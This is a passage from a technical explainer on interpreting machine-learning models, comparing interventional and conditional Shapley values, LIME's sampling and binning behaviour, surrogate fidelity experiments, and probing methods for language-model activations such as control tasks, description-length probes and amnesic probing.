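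This helps people who want to learn about drug use, but it is a drawback for someone who wants to explain a particular network. A surrogate and the network can have matching conditional SHAP values merely because both are accurate. The match would then be evidence about the data, and very little evidence that the two models use the same inputs.

Conditional values are also difficult to compute, because we usually don't know the conditional distributions. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if we estimate them using only exact matches in the data, and every value in a record is unique, then all the features get equal credit whatever the model does, because any single feature identifies the record. We can count near matches too, but the answer then depends on how near they have to be.

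Most methods therefore fit another model. Frye and colleagues train a second network to predict the first one's output from partial records, so the conditional values themselves come from a surrogate. On the drug data, their surrogate's squared error was 0.0441, and the best possible was 0.0436. They could not calculate the best possible error for the larger datasets. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) instead uses models pretrained to make predictions about unfamiliar tables.

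### Choosing by purpose

Chen and colleagues think that both sides are right about different questions. In their mortality experiment, a linear model used age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict whether a person would die within five years. When they added body mass index, which was not an input, to the explanation, it received conditional credit and the other features' conditional values shrank, even though the model had not changed. They suggest that this behaviour could help to detect a model that relies on stand-ins for a sensitive feature, but they acknowledge that checking the correlations could do this too.

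The loan experiment used a logistic regression trained to predict who would default on a loan from LendingClub. Each applicant's features were ranked twice, once by interventional Shapley values and once by conditional ones. The top features in each ranking were then set to their averages one at a time, up to ten. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one.

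The interventional ranking had a built-in advantage, because in a model whose log-odds are linear, a feature's interventional value is exactly the change in log-odds from setting that feature to its average. The result still matters to an applicant who wants to know which inputs affect the output of the bank's formula. It is weaker evidence about what an applicant should do, since applicants can't change inputs such as their age.

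In the gene experiment, Chen and colleagues used real measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients but simulated the response to a drug. They chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random and made the response equal to the sum of their activity levels plus noise. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. If the lasso keeps the wrong gene, its interventional values give the right one no credit. Conditional values spread credit over the group, and ranking genes by them recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional values.

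Observational SHAP values give credit to genes that merely correlate with the right ones, so they are better for choosing which genes to test in the laboratory than for identifying causes. Chen and colleagues' other solution is to keep interventional values but train an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features. A biologist can change the model because they aren't trying to explain it, but an auditor has to explain the original model.

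### Objections to both versions

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) argues that neither interventional nor conditional Shapley values work as a general measure of feature importance. It calls the choice between them a catch-22 because interventional values depend on unrealistic records, while conditional values depend on which features we include.

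Adding a feature to the list can change the conditional SHAP values of the others, even when the model stays the same. Let $A$ and $B$ be independent features with average 0, let the model return $A\times B$, and suppose that both equal 1. Knowing only one of them leaves the expected output at 0, so each gets a conditional value of 1/2. Now add a third feature, $C$, that is always an exact copy of $B$. The output is known once $A$ and either copy are revealed. $A$ completes the pair unless it is revealed first, which happens in a third of the possible orders, so its value rises to 2/3. $B$ and $C$ get 1/6 each, so their combined share is 1/3, whereas $B$ alone had 1/2. Two auditors with different lists of features could therefore disagree about how much a sensitive feature matters.

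Some of the problems have nothing to do with correlation. If a model multiplies several independent features that all average 0, each feature gets an equal share of the output, even if one value is 10 and another is 0.1. Shapley values also don't say what would happen if a feature changed. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with one normally distributed input:

$$f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$$

The average output is 0 and the output at $x=1$ is 2, so the input has a Shapley value of 2. The output is already at its maximum at $x=1$, so this positive value does not mean that a higher $x$ would raise it.

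A surrogate can match a network's output and Shapley values at a point and still respond in the opposite way when the input changes. Like the network in the example, the model $g(x)=2x$ has an average output of 0 and a Shapley value of 2 at $x=1$, but increasing $x$ raises its output and lowers the network's. To show that two models depend on the input in the same way, a researcher has to compare their outputs after the relevant change to the input.

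Kumar and colleagues recommend replacing Shapley values with methods designed for specific questions. Their objections to treating a Shapley value as *the* importance of a feature are convincing, but they don't rule out narrower uses, such as checking whether a model responds to a feature at all. Even then, a value of zero can hide effects that cancel out.

### Restricted and causal versions

Taufiq and colleagues propose a compromise called ManifoldShap. It fills in missing features without regard to the known ones, as interventional SHAP does, but discards any filled-in record outside a chosen region of realistic data. This suits surrogates well because, if the surrogate is within $\delta$ of the network everywhere in that region, each of the surrogate's ManifoldShap values is within $2\delta$ of the network's.

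One test of ManifoldShap used a model that depended on only the first of two features, whose correlation was 0.85. ManifoldShap ranked the unused second feature first for 4% of the test points. The model was then changed to respond strongly to the second feature outside a region that held 99.9% of the data. After this change, interventional Shapley values ranked the second feature first for more than half of the test points, while ManifoldShap did so for about 10%.

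This compromise still involves the trade-off. For the two thermometers, a region containing 99.9% of the data is a narrow band. When the second thermometer reads 1, the band allows readings of the first between about 0.49 and 1.49, which average 0.91. The network's ManifoldShap values at (1, 1) are then roughly (0.55, 0.45), much closer to the conditional values than to (1, 0). A wider region would identify the right thermometer more clearly, but the surrogate would have to match the network on more unrealistic records.

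Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) take a causal approach in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*. Suppose $X_1$ affects a model's output both directly and through another input, $X_2$. Interventional values omit the indirect effect because they fill in $X_2$ as if $X_1$ had no influence on it. Conditional values include it, but they also let $X_2$ change the expected value of $X_1$, which reverses cause and effect. Sun and colleagues draw causal relationships as arrows and divide credit among the arrows instead of the features.

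Researchers have to supply the causal diagram themselves, and it describes the world outside the model. Even a surrogate that matched its network on every possible input would provide no evidence that the arrows are right. The method may suit someone who wants to know what would happen if a person's circumstances changed, but finding out which fields a network uses does not require a diagram.

### How analysts respond to them

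Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of Shapley value version affects the people who use these explanations. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases such as loan applications and financial transactions. They saw a model's risk score either alone or with one of eight versions of Shapley value, all displayed in the same way.

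None of the eight reliably improved the accuracy of participants' decisions. Conditional values raised the odds that a participant reported greater confidence by 58% compared with no explanation. Ordinary interventional values raised those odds by 11%, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. Participants found one interventional variant clearest. It fills in each missing feature separately, so it breaks even the correlations among the missing features.

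Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained a model to predict Shapley values quickly, then checked it against a slower, more exact calculation of the same type of value. The two agreed on the top feature 80% of the time for interventional values but only 63% of the time for conditional values, the version that raised confidence most.

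## LIME and sampling away from real data

The dispute over SHAP is about which inputs to run through a network when some features are missing. LIME requires the same choice. Because LIME fits an explicit surrogate, we can also measure how well the surrogate matches the network in different regions of the input space.

### The algorithm

As we saw with the newsgroup post, LIME runs the network on altered copies of an input and fits a short linear model to the outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues do this in four steps:

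1. Rewrite the input in terms that people can read. For text, this is a list of the words present. For images, it is a list of patches of similar pixels.
2. Make altered copies. LIME picks at random how many words to keep and which ones, or greys out random patches.
3. Run the network on each copy, and weight the copy by its closeness to the original, using $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$. Here $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$, the bandwidth, sets how quickly the weights shrink.
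4. Choose up to $K$ features with a lasso, then fit a linear model to those features by weighted least squares. Its coefficients are the explanation.

The first step, representing an image as patches, limits what LIME can explain. If a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro", no list of patches can explain why, because every patch is sepia. Ribeiro and colleagues give this example and add that a linear model can't be faithful to a network that is highly nonlinear even near the input. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the altered copies and showing users the result. This score is useful, but it measures fidelity only on the altered copies, which may look nothing like the inputs the network normally receives.

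### What the coefficients converge to

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, worked out what the standard software computes for tables of numbers. By default, the software divides each feature into four bins that hold equal shares of the training data. To make an altered record, it picks a bin at random for each feature separately and draws a value from that bin. The surrogate's inputs indicate only whether each feature is in the same bin as in the original record.

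As the number of samples grows, the coefficients settle on fixed values. If all samples have equal weight, Garreau and von Luxburg's formula for feature $j$ simplifies to

$$\beta_j=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\mid x_j\text{ in the original's bin}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\mid x_j\text{ in any other bin}\big]$$

Both averages include records very unlike the original. The distance weights are supposed to make the comparison local, but the default weights hardly do. With $d$ features, a sample that falls in a different bin on $k$ of them gets a weight of $e^{-k/(1.5d)}$. A sample that differs on every feature therefore counts about half as much as one that matches on every feature.

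The bins can matter more than the weights. Suppose that a model simply adds up its features, and that each feature is spread evenly between −10 and 10. The model's slope for each feature is 1 everywhere, but the LIME coefficient depends on the bins:

| Feature's value | Coefficient with four bins | Coefficient with five bins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 0 |
| 4.9 | 3.3 | 5 |
| 5.1 | 10 | 5 |

With four bins, moving from 4.9 to 5.1 triples the coefficient because the value crosses a bin boundary. With five bins, a value of 1 falls in the middle bin, where the average output equals the average over the other bins, so the coefficient is 0 however steep the model's slope is. Garreau and von Luxburg saw this in an experiment with ten features, where going from four bins to five eliminated the whole explanation.

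All these coefficients are correct values of the quantity the formula defines. They mislead people who take them as the effect of a small change, or who read 0 as "not used".

A nonlinear example shows that LIME's default settings are far from local. Suppose a model with two such features returns 1 if both are above 5, and 0 otherwise. For a record at (7, −7), the output is 0 and stays 0 under any small change. LIME with four bins still gives the first feature a coefficient of about 0.23, because some samples in the record's bin for that feature also have a second feature above 5.

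*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) applies a simplified version of LIME to the function $10x_1-10x_2$ and gets coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1. Reducing the bandwidth from 1 to 0.53 removed the second feature from the explanation. Changing the bandwidth can even reverse a coefficient's sign, as Garreau and von Luxburg found for a model trained on wine data.

A sign change need not mean that either explanation is wrong. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) fitted surrogates to a network inside circles of different sizes around the same point. The first feature's coefficient was positive in the largest circle and negative in the smaller ones. The surrogates described different regions of a curved decision boundary. Poyiadzi and colleagues recommend showing users a range of sizes, which seems better than hiding the choice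 in a default setting.

The analysis also found a strength of LIME, which is that a feature the model ignores gets a coefficient of 0, apart from sampling noise. LIME would therefore give the unused thermometer no credit, however closely the two readings agree in the data. This works only because LIME draws each feature separately, which creates records in which the thermometers disagree.

LIME coefficients, like Shapley values, are linear in the model's outputs, so two models with close outputs get close coefficients. If the outputs never differ by more than $\varepsilon$, the combined distance between the coefficients is at most about $14\varepsilon$ with ten features and default settings, according to Garreau and von Luxburg's bound. But the outputs have to be close on every record the sampler could produce, including unrealistic ones.

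### Fidelity near the explained point

Burger tested three things that can go wrong with local surrogates. The first experiment used the toy problem we met earlier, where surrogates fitted around 50 points agreed with the network less near those points than farther away. The full results are:

| Distance from the explained point | Share of evaluation points | Mean squared disagreement | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
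| Below 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.79 |
| Whole neighbourhood | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.74 |

"Skill" measures how much better the surrogate predicts the network's output than a constant guess equal to the network's average output in that neighbourhood. A skill of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than the constant. Near the explained points, the surrogates were only modestly better than the constant. At the points themselves, where the network's output was about 0.5, they were off by 0.19 on average.

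The result is probably worse than it would be for many LIME fits, because all 50 points lay on the decision boundary, where a network's output tends to change quickly, and the surrogates used no distance weights. But people often want explanations of borderline decisions, and LIME's default weights for tabular data would do little to help. Anyone who reports a fidelity score for a local surrogate should also report its error at the explained point, which takes only one query to each model.

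### Impossible records

The second experiment tested whether the altered inputs were physically possible. Burger took five numerical features from US census records: age, years of education, capital gain, capital loss and weekly hours of work. For each of 250 people, Burger generated 5,000 altered records by adding random noise, then checked them against constraints such as non-negative age and at most 168 hours of work a week.

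When the noise was independent for each feature, 72.9% of the records broke at least one constraint, compared with 73.2% when it preserved the correlations between features. Most of the violations were negative capital gains or losses. For a person with neither, the noise makes each figure negative half the time, so at least one is negative in 75% of the records. Preserving correlations doesn't help because the noise can still push a value below zero.

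Noise that preserves the correlations between features does help avoid combinations of values that are possible but very unusual. In a breast-cancer dataset, the radius and perimeter of cell nuclei have a correlation of about 0.998. Independent noise produced unusual pairs of these values 66% of the time, compared with 12% for noise that preserved the correlation. For radius and texture, which are weakly correlated, the rate was about 7% with either kind of noise.

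The 73% figure depends on the features and settings used in that test. On a different set of six census features, without capital gain or loss, LIME's own sampler broke a physical constraint in only 0.2% of records. Burger had also switched off LIME's default bins for the test that produced the 73%. With the bins on, every value stays within the range of the training data, so LIME could not generate a negative capital gain if the data contain none. It would still combine values regardless of whether they occur together.

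### Different coefficients, similar fidelity

In the third experiment, Burger changed only how LIME got its samples. The model was a random forest that predicted income from the six features. For each of 250 people, Burger took the 150 most similar training records and drew samples from them, either as whole records or after shuffling some of the columns to break the links between features. LIME then weighted the samples and fitted its linear model as usual. For each person, Burger scored every surrogate on the same 50 real records near that person, none of which the fit had used.

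| Samples | Top feature differs from reference | Mean squared disagreement | Samples flagged as unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole records (reference) | – | 0.00642 | 4.2% |
| Whole records, drawn again | 8.0% | 0.00642 | 4.2% |
| Numerical columns shuffled | 16.4% | 0.00641 | 4.4% |
| Categorical columns shuffled | 17.6% | 0.00658 | 4.8% |
| All columns shuffled | 20.4% | 0.00656 | 4.8% |
| LIME's own sampler | 90.0% | 0.01718 | 35.9% |

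Shuffling all the columns changed the most important feature for a fifth of the people but barely changed the fidelity. Some of this is chance, since drawing the samples again changed the top feature for 8%. The rest is an effect of the shuffling, and a fidelity score would not have revealed it, because several linear models can fit a nonlinear model about equally well while giving its features different weights.

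The shuffled samples were hardly more unusual than the whole records, probably because among similar people, few strong correlations remain for shuffling to break. This part of the experiment shows that coefficients are sensitive to sampling even when the samples look realistic, but it is a weak test of how unrealistic samples affect them.

LIME's own sampler did much worse on every measure, including fidelity. Its error at the explained point was 0.089, compared with 0.043 for whole records. But the sampler also draws from the whole population instead of from similar people, so Burger could not say how much of the difference came from unrealistic combinations. The cause may not matter much to someone who wants to know how the forest treats people like this one, because local records gave a more faithful surrogate.

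### An outlier detector with a known answer

Burger's experiments can't show that an explanation is wrong, because nobody knows the right coefficients for a random forest. Frye and colleagues built a test of SHAP with a known answer. They generated 10,000 records with 20 features each. In 99% of the records, all the features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, which was 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. They then trained an outlier detector, which classified every record correctly.

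A record is an outlier here because its first five features disagree with the rest, so those five should have the largest Shapley values. An explanation counted as an error if even one of its top five features was wrong. Interventional values had an error rate of one quarter when the readings had very little noise, and two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional values had a far lower error rate.

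The errors arise because filling in missing features creates new outliers. For example, in a smaller version with three sensors, the sensors in normal records all read 0 or all read 1, equally often, and the detector returns 1 if they disagree and 0 if they agree. In the outlier (1, 0, 0), the first sensor differs from the other two.

Suppose that only the second sensor's reading of 0 is known. The interventional version copies the other two readings from a random record. Half the time they are both 1, so the filled-in record is (1, 0, 1), which the detector flags. The expected output rises from 0 to 0.5, and the second sensor gets credit for an outlier that the calculation created. In the conditional version, the other sensors almost always read 0 when the second one does, so the output stays close to 0. Averaging over all orders gives:

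| Shapley values for (1, 0, 0) | First sensor | Second sensor | Third sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Conditional | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The interventional values still put the right sensor first, but by a smaller margin. With 20 noisy features and a trained detector, a smaller margin makes it easier for a wrong feature to outrank a right one. To check the cause, Frye and colleagues looked at the detector's outputs on filled-in records that kept none of the five odd readings. The outputs matched those for normal records when the filling was conditional, but many were in the range for outliers when it was interventional.

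Tabular LIME should be even more prone to this problem. Interventional SHAP copies all the missing values from one record, so they are consistent with one another. LIME draws every feature separately, so nearly all of its altered records would mix 0s and 1s.

The interventional values correctly describe how the detector responds to mixed records, but its response to the record in question also points to the first sensor. Changing that sensor to 0 makes the detector return 0, whereas changing either of the others to 1 leaves its output at 1. The interventional calculation dilutes this difference by averaging over records in which a different sensor disagrees with the other two.

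### Whether behaviour on unreal inputs should count

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that LIME and SHAP can give different explanations for models that behave alike on real data. People disagree about whether this is a fault in the explanations.

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes that the explanation of a real input should not depend on how the model behaves off the data manifold, and that different models should be able to have different explanations. These principles conflict for the two thermometer models if the readings always agree, because the models then differ only on records that don't occur in the real data. According to *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026), the explanations should differ for records on which the models use different features, but not for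 real records on which they behave identically.

The reply is that a network's behaviour on unreal inputs is still its behaviour. Chen and colleagues think that most uses of explainable AI aim to explain the model itself. The reply is especially strong for debugging, because "unreal" only means absent from past data. If the first thermometer breaks and reads 40 degrees too high, the network will receive a record unlike any in its training data, and its output will also be 40 degrees too high. An engineer who had seen only explanations based on realistic records might not know that the network relied on that sensor alone.

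This justifies only unreal inputs that the deployed system could receive, through a fault, a change in the population or a deliberate attack. A broken thermometer is a realistic danger, but a census form that rejects negative numbers will never send the network a negative capital gain. Training does little to control the network's output on such a record, and a surrogate that has to fit that output may describe possible records less well. Burger also accepts unreal inputs in a study of robustness, as long as the study states that goal.

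Even when unreal inputs matter, a single LIME fit is a poor way to study them. It combines plausible records, possible faults and impossible records into one set of coefficients, so the reader can't tell which kind of record produced a large coefficient. An engineer worried about a broken sensor can instead change that sensor's reading in a real record and run the network on it.

### The cost of realistic samples

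If an explanation is meant to describe plausible inputs, its samples should be plausible too. Drawing such samples requires knowing which values occur together. Frye and colleagues could calculate this exactly in the outlier test because they had written the rules that generated the data. With real data, estimating it usually requires another fitted model, as with conditional Shapley values.

Deleting words from "The movie was bad" can leave "movie bad", which few reviewers would write. Some recent methods use generative models to produce more realistic samples. *LIME-LLM* (2026) has a language model write fluent variations instead of deleting words. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) proposes replacing the usual blanked-out patches in images with photorealistic changes.

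The new samples may look realistic and still distort the explanation. Suppose a network recognises a dog by its head. If LIME hides the head and an image generator fills the gap with another dog's head, the network's output will hardly change, and LIME will give the head little weight. A language model could likewise replace "bad" with "awful", or change the tone of the rest of the sentence along with the word. An unexpected coefficient could come from the network, the linear surrogate or the generator. Testing the generator on typical data gives only limited evidence that it is reliable, because people often want explanations of unusual cases, for which the generator had the fewest training examples.

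Burger's whole-record samples don't require a generator. They never broke a physical constraint, and surrogates fitted to them had less than half the error of surrogates fitted to samples from LIME's own sampler. But the method requires enough real records near the person in question, and it leaves correlated features correlated. When two features have a correlation of 0.99, the variance of each fitted coefficient is about 50 times what it would be if the features were independent and the leftover error were the same. A surrogate fitted only to real thermometer readings may therefore reproduce a nonlinear network's outputs well but reveal little about which thermometer the network uses.

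## Probes: what the probe learns and what the network uses

Researchers fit a probe to human labels, such as "noun" or "verb", whereas LIME fits a surrogate to the network's outputs. A probe's accuracy is therefore not a fidelity score. Whether high accuracy is evidence about the network depends on how much of the task the probe itself learned and whether the network uses the information the probe found.

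### How to train a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model's activations distinguish nouns from verbs. They take sentences in which people have tagged every word, run the network on each sentence, and record a vector of activations $h$ at one layer for each word. The network's weights stay fixed. The researcher then trains a classifier to predict a word's tag from its vector, and measures the accuracy on sentences that they held back. The simplest probe is linear:

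$$p(\text{tag}\mid h)=\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b)$$

Training sets the weights $W$ and $b$. Each tag's score is a weighted sum of the activations, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. A multilayer probe is a small neural network with one or more hidden layers, so it can combine activations in ways a weighted sum can't.

The probe takes only one word's vector as input at a time. To tag an ambiguous word like "love" correctly, it needs a vector that carries some information about the rest of the sentence. But most words nearly always have the same tag, so a probe can also do well by identifying the word from its vector and memorizing that word's usual tag.

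### Random labels as a control

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how much a probe can memorise by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same in every sentence. "Cat" might always be tagged as an adjective. The network can't have learned these tags in training, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task and define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

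They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, with 45 possible tags and about 40,000 training sentences.

| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

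Adding a large hidden layer to the linear probe raised its accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by more than 21 points on the random tags. Dropout, which was the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help, but shrinking the hidden layer and training on fewer sentences did.

Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have memorised its answers. Hewitt and Liang compared the errors of a multilayer probe and a linear one. The multilayer probe often mistook singular names that end in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", for plurals, and the linear probe did so much less often. Hewitt and Liang guess that the multilayer probe detects signs of plurality and signs of being a name separately, then combines them. If so, the probe partly constructed the category "plural name" itself.

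Simple probes can also miss information. When the task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, a bilinear probe (the closest equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of words) was 89.0% accurate, and a probe with one hidden layer was 92.3% accurate. The activations may contain some information about sentence structure in a form that the simpler probe can't extract.

Selectivity also changes how the layers compare. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang also tried a version of ELMo with untrained layers on top of its word embeddings. The linear probe reached 96.3% there, and a multilayer probe did slightly better on the untrained layers than on the trained second layer. The linear probe's selectivity on the untrained layers was only 20.6, which suggests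 that it depended more on recognising individual words there. Judged by accuracy alone, training would seem to have taught the second layer almost nothing about parts of speech.

### The case for the most accurate probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that a good probe is a restrained one. They think the natural purpose of probing is to measure how much information the activations $R$ carry about the tag $T$, which is the mutual information

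$$I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the tag before we see the activations, in bits, and $H(T\mid R)$ is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can calculate the second term exactly, but a probe's expected prediction loss, or cross-entropy, can't be lower than it. Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the information:

$$I(T;R)\ \ge\ H(T)-(\text{the probe's cross-entropy})$$

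Suppose nouns and verbs are equally common, so that $H(T)$ is 1 bit. A linear probe with a cross-entropy of 0.3 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits about the tag. If a larger probe reduces the cross-entropy to 0.1 bits, they carry at least 0.9. Both statements are true, but restricting the larger probe would only make the estimate worse. Pimentel and colleagues therefore think that Hewitt and Liang posed a false choice between activations that encode the tags and a probe that learned the task. A probe that recognises a word and remembers its usual tag is using information that is in the activations.

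By the same reasoning, the network's activations can't contain more information about the tags than the sentence does, because the network computes them from the sentence. If every word in every sentence gets a different vector, which is almost certain, the activations contain exactly as much information about the tags as the sentence. That would also hold for an untrained network. Pimentel and colleagues accept this, and say it casts doubt on whether probing for linguistic properties is well founded. They call for a more formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

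This method of estimating mutual information is correct, but if the result is the same for every layer and for an untrained network, we can't use it to learn what a particular layer has done with the sentence. A linear probe is more useful for that because it measures how well a weighted sum of the layer's activations predicts the property being probed.

Pimentel and colleagues also measured how much information the activations of BERT, another language model, provide beyond the word's identity. For parts of speech, their estimate was higher with BERT's activations than with word identity alone in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, it was higher in every language they analysed, but by at most 12%. They interpret this comparison as a measure of how much context matters for the task, not of what BERT has learned.

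*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) narrows the disagreement. It argues that even people who want to estimate mutual information should use a control to choose their probe, rather than cross-entropy alone, and that randomising the labels is equivalent to randomising the representations.

### Measuring the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a way to measure ease of extraction. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the tags, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct tag a probability $p$, sending that tag takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 1 bit if $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.015 bits if $p$ is 0.99. Bob doesn't have the probe at first, so the total must also include the bits needed to get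 it to him.

In one version, Alice never sends the probe. She sends a small batch of tags without any model, and both of them train the same probe on that batch. She uses the probe to encode a larger batch, they both retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. With $K$ possible tags and $t_1$ tags in the first batch, the total is

$$L=t_1\log_2 K-\sum_i \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(\text{batch } i+1)$$

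where $\theta_i$ is the probe after $i$ batches. If the activations separate nouns from verbs cleanly, the probe learns this from a few examples and the later batches cost very little. If the probe has to memorise each word, most of the tags are expensive to send.

Another version charges directly for the information in the probe's weights. Voita and Titov used it on ELMo, with these results:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
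|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 kilobits | 267 kilobits |
| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 kilobits | 470 kilobits |
| Second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 kilobits | 612 kilobits |

Sending the tags without a model would take about 5,100 kilobits. On the first layer, the probe's accuracies on the real and random tags differed by less than 6 points, but the random tags took over five times as many bits. On the word embeddings, the probe was more accurate on the random tags, so its selectivity was negative, but it still needed fewer bits for the real ones. Voita and Titov also found that code lengths stayed stable across ten probe designs, so researchers don't have to search for a selective design.

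The two measures give different answers about which layer represents parts of speech better. Selectivity is higher for the second layer, but the code for the real tags is shorter for the first. Both answers can be right, since the tags are easier to read from the first layer and individual words are harder to recognise in the second. Anyone comparing layers has to decide which of these facts they care about.

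### What the random labels measure

Hewitt and Liang assumed that only the probe could learn random tags. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this by resetting all of GPT-2's weights to random values. If the assumption were right, probes would memorise random tags about equally well from the trained and the untrained network.

| Method | Trained network, real tags | Trained network, random tags | Untrained network, real tags | Untrained network, random tags |
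|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |
| Multilayer probe | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |

Accuracy on the random tags fell for every method, so this accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. A likely reason is that training makes individual words easier to recognise. Low selectivity can therefore result from a network that keeps word identities easy to read, from an overpowered probe, or from both.

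The last row shows prompting, which Li and colleagues proposed in place of a separate probe. They put the question to GPT-2 itself, after a trained prefix that steers it towards answering. Prompting is the worst of the three methods by selectivity (19.8, compared with 40.8 for the linear probe) but the best by the untrained-network test, where it scores barely above the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag. Li and colleagues trust the untrained-network test more. But prompting works through the network's own layers, so scrambling those layers may break the method as well as remove the information. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet explain the result.

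Neither control is enough to show that a probe reads only what the representation contains, so both are worth reporting. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends random labels, random representations and the simplest probe that works. It adds that causal abstraction, which maps a network onto a proposed algorithm, has a similar weakness, because a complex enough mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to the algorithm.

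### Information that the network ignores

A probe can pass all these tests and still find information that the network doesn't use to produce its output. Suppose the thermometer network copies both readings into its activations, $h=(x_1,x_2)$, and its last layer returns $x_1$. A linear probe can read $x_2$ perfectly without memorising anything, yet changing $x_2$ in the activations would not change the output.

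Finding out whether a network uses some information requires an intervention. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes the information and observes how the network's behaviour changes. If $w$ is the direction that a linear probe uses to read a yes/no property, the part of $h$ along that direction can be subtracted:

$$\tilde h=h-\frac{h\cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

The probe now gives every input the same score. Other directions may still reveal the property, so the researcher trains a new probe on $\tilde h$, removes its direction too, and repeats until no linear probe does better than chance. The network then finishes its computation from the altered activations. In one experiment, the researchers removed part-of-speech information from BERT just before the layer that predicts words and measured the effect on its predictions. Overall, they found that high probe accuracy does not mean that the network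 uses the information for its main task.

The method depends on removing all of the target information and nothing else. Barez and colleagues point out that removal can leave some of that information behind or damage other information. A drop in performance could therefore result from the damage to other information, while stable performance could mean that the network had another copy of the target information or another way to get the answer.

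Evidence from training also shows a difference between what a probe can read and what matters to the network. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, tracked 12 linguistic properties while two small language models were trained. At each stage they measured a probe's selectivity and how sensitive the network's prediction loss was to small changes along the probe's directions, compared with a control task. For most properties, this sensitivity first peaked before selectivity rose most steeply. For parts of speech in the larger network, it then declined, although probe performance usually kept rising throughout training. Sensitivity to small changes is only a rough guide to what the network uses, but it clearly changed differently from selectivity during training.

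### Why removing one direction is not enough

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that removing only the original probe's direction doesn't establish whether the network needs the property. Many researchers take this shortcut and conclude that the network needs the property if its accuracy drops sharply, and that it doesn't if accuracy hardly changes.

Suppose a network stores a property $y$ twice, so that $h=(y,y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Removing the probe's direction leaves $(0,y)$. The old probe fails, but a new one can read the second copy perfectly. How much the network's performance drops depends on which copy the later layers read. If they read the first, the network fails even though $h$ still contains $y$. If they read the second, it works as before even though it needs $y$.

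Jiang trained small networks on three tasks that require keeping track of something: reporting at each step in a string of 0s and 1s whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, tracking how a series of moves has rearranged three objects, and counting how deeply brackets are nested. Across all three tasks, Jiang removed the probe's direction and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's in 58 of 60 runs.

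The odd-or-even task is a good test because the network has to report the parity, so its last layer must contain it in some form. Removing only one direction can make information the network needs look almost unnecessary. On this task and the rearrangement task, the networks lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy this way, and often none. When Jiang removed directions one after another, as in amnesic probing, up to a limit of 100 out of 128, the networks lost 78–98% of their accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 4%.

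The random directions are an essential control because deleting most of a layer can harm performance whatever the deleted part contains. On the bracket task, removing 100 random directions reduced above-chance accuracy by 31–64%. Jiang therefore also tried removing only 32 directions. In one network, this reduced above-chance accuracy by 83% when the directions came from probes and by 4% when they were random.

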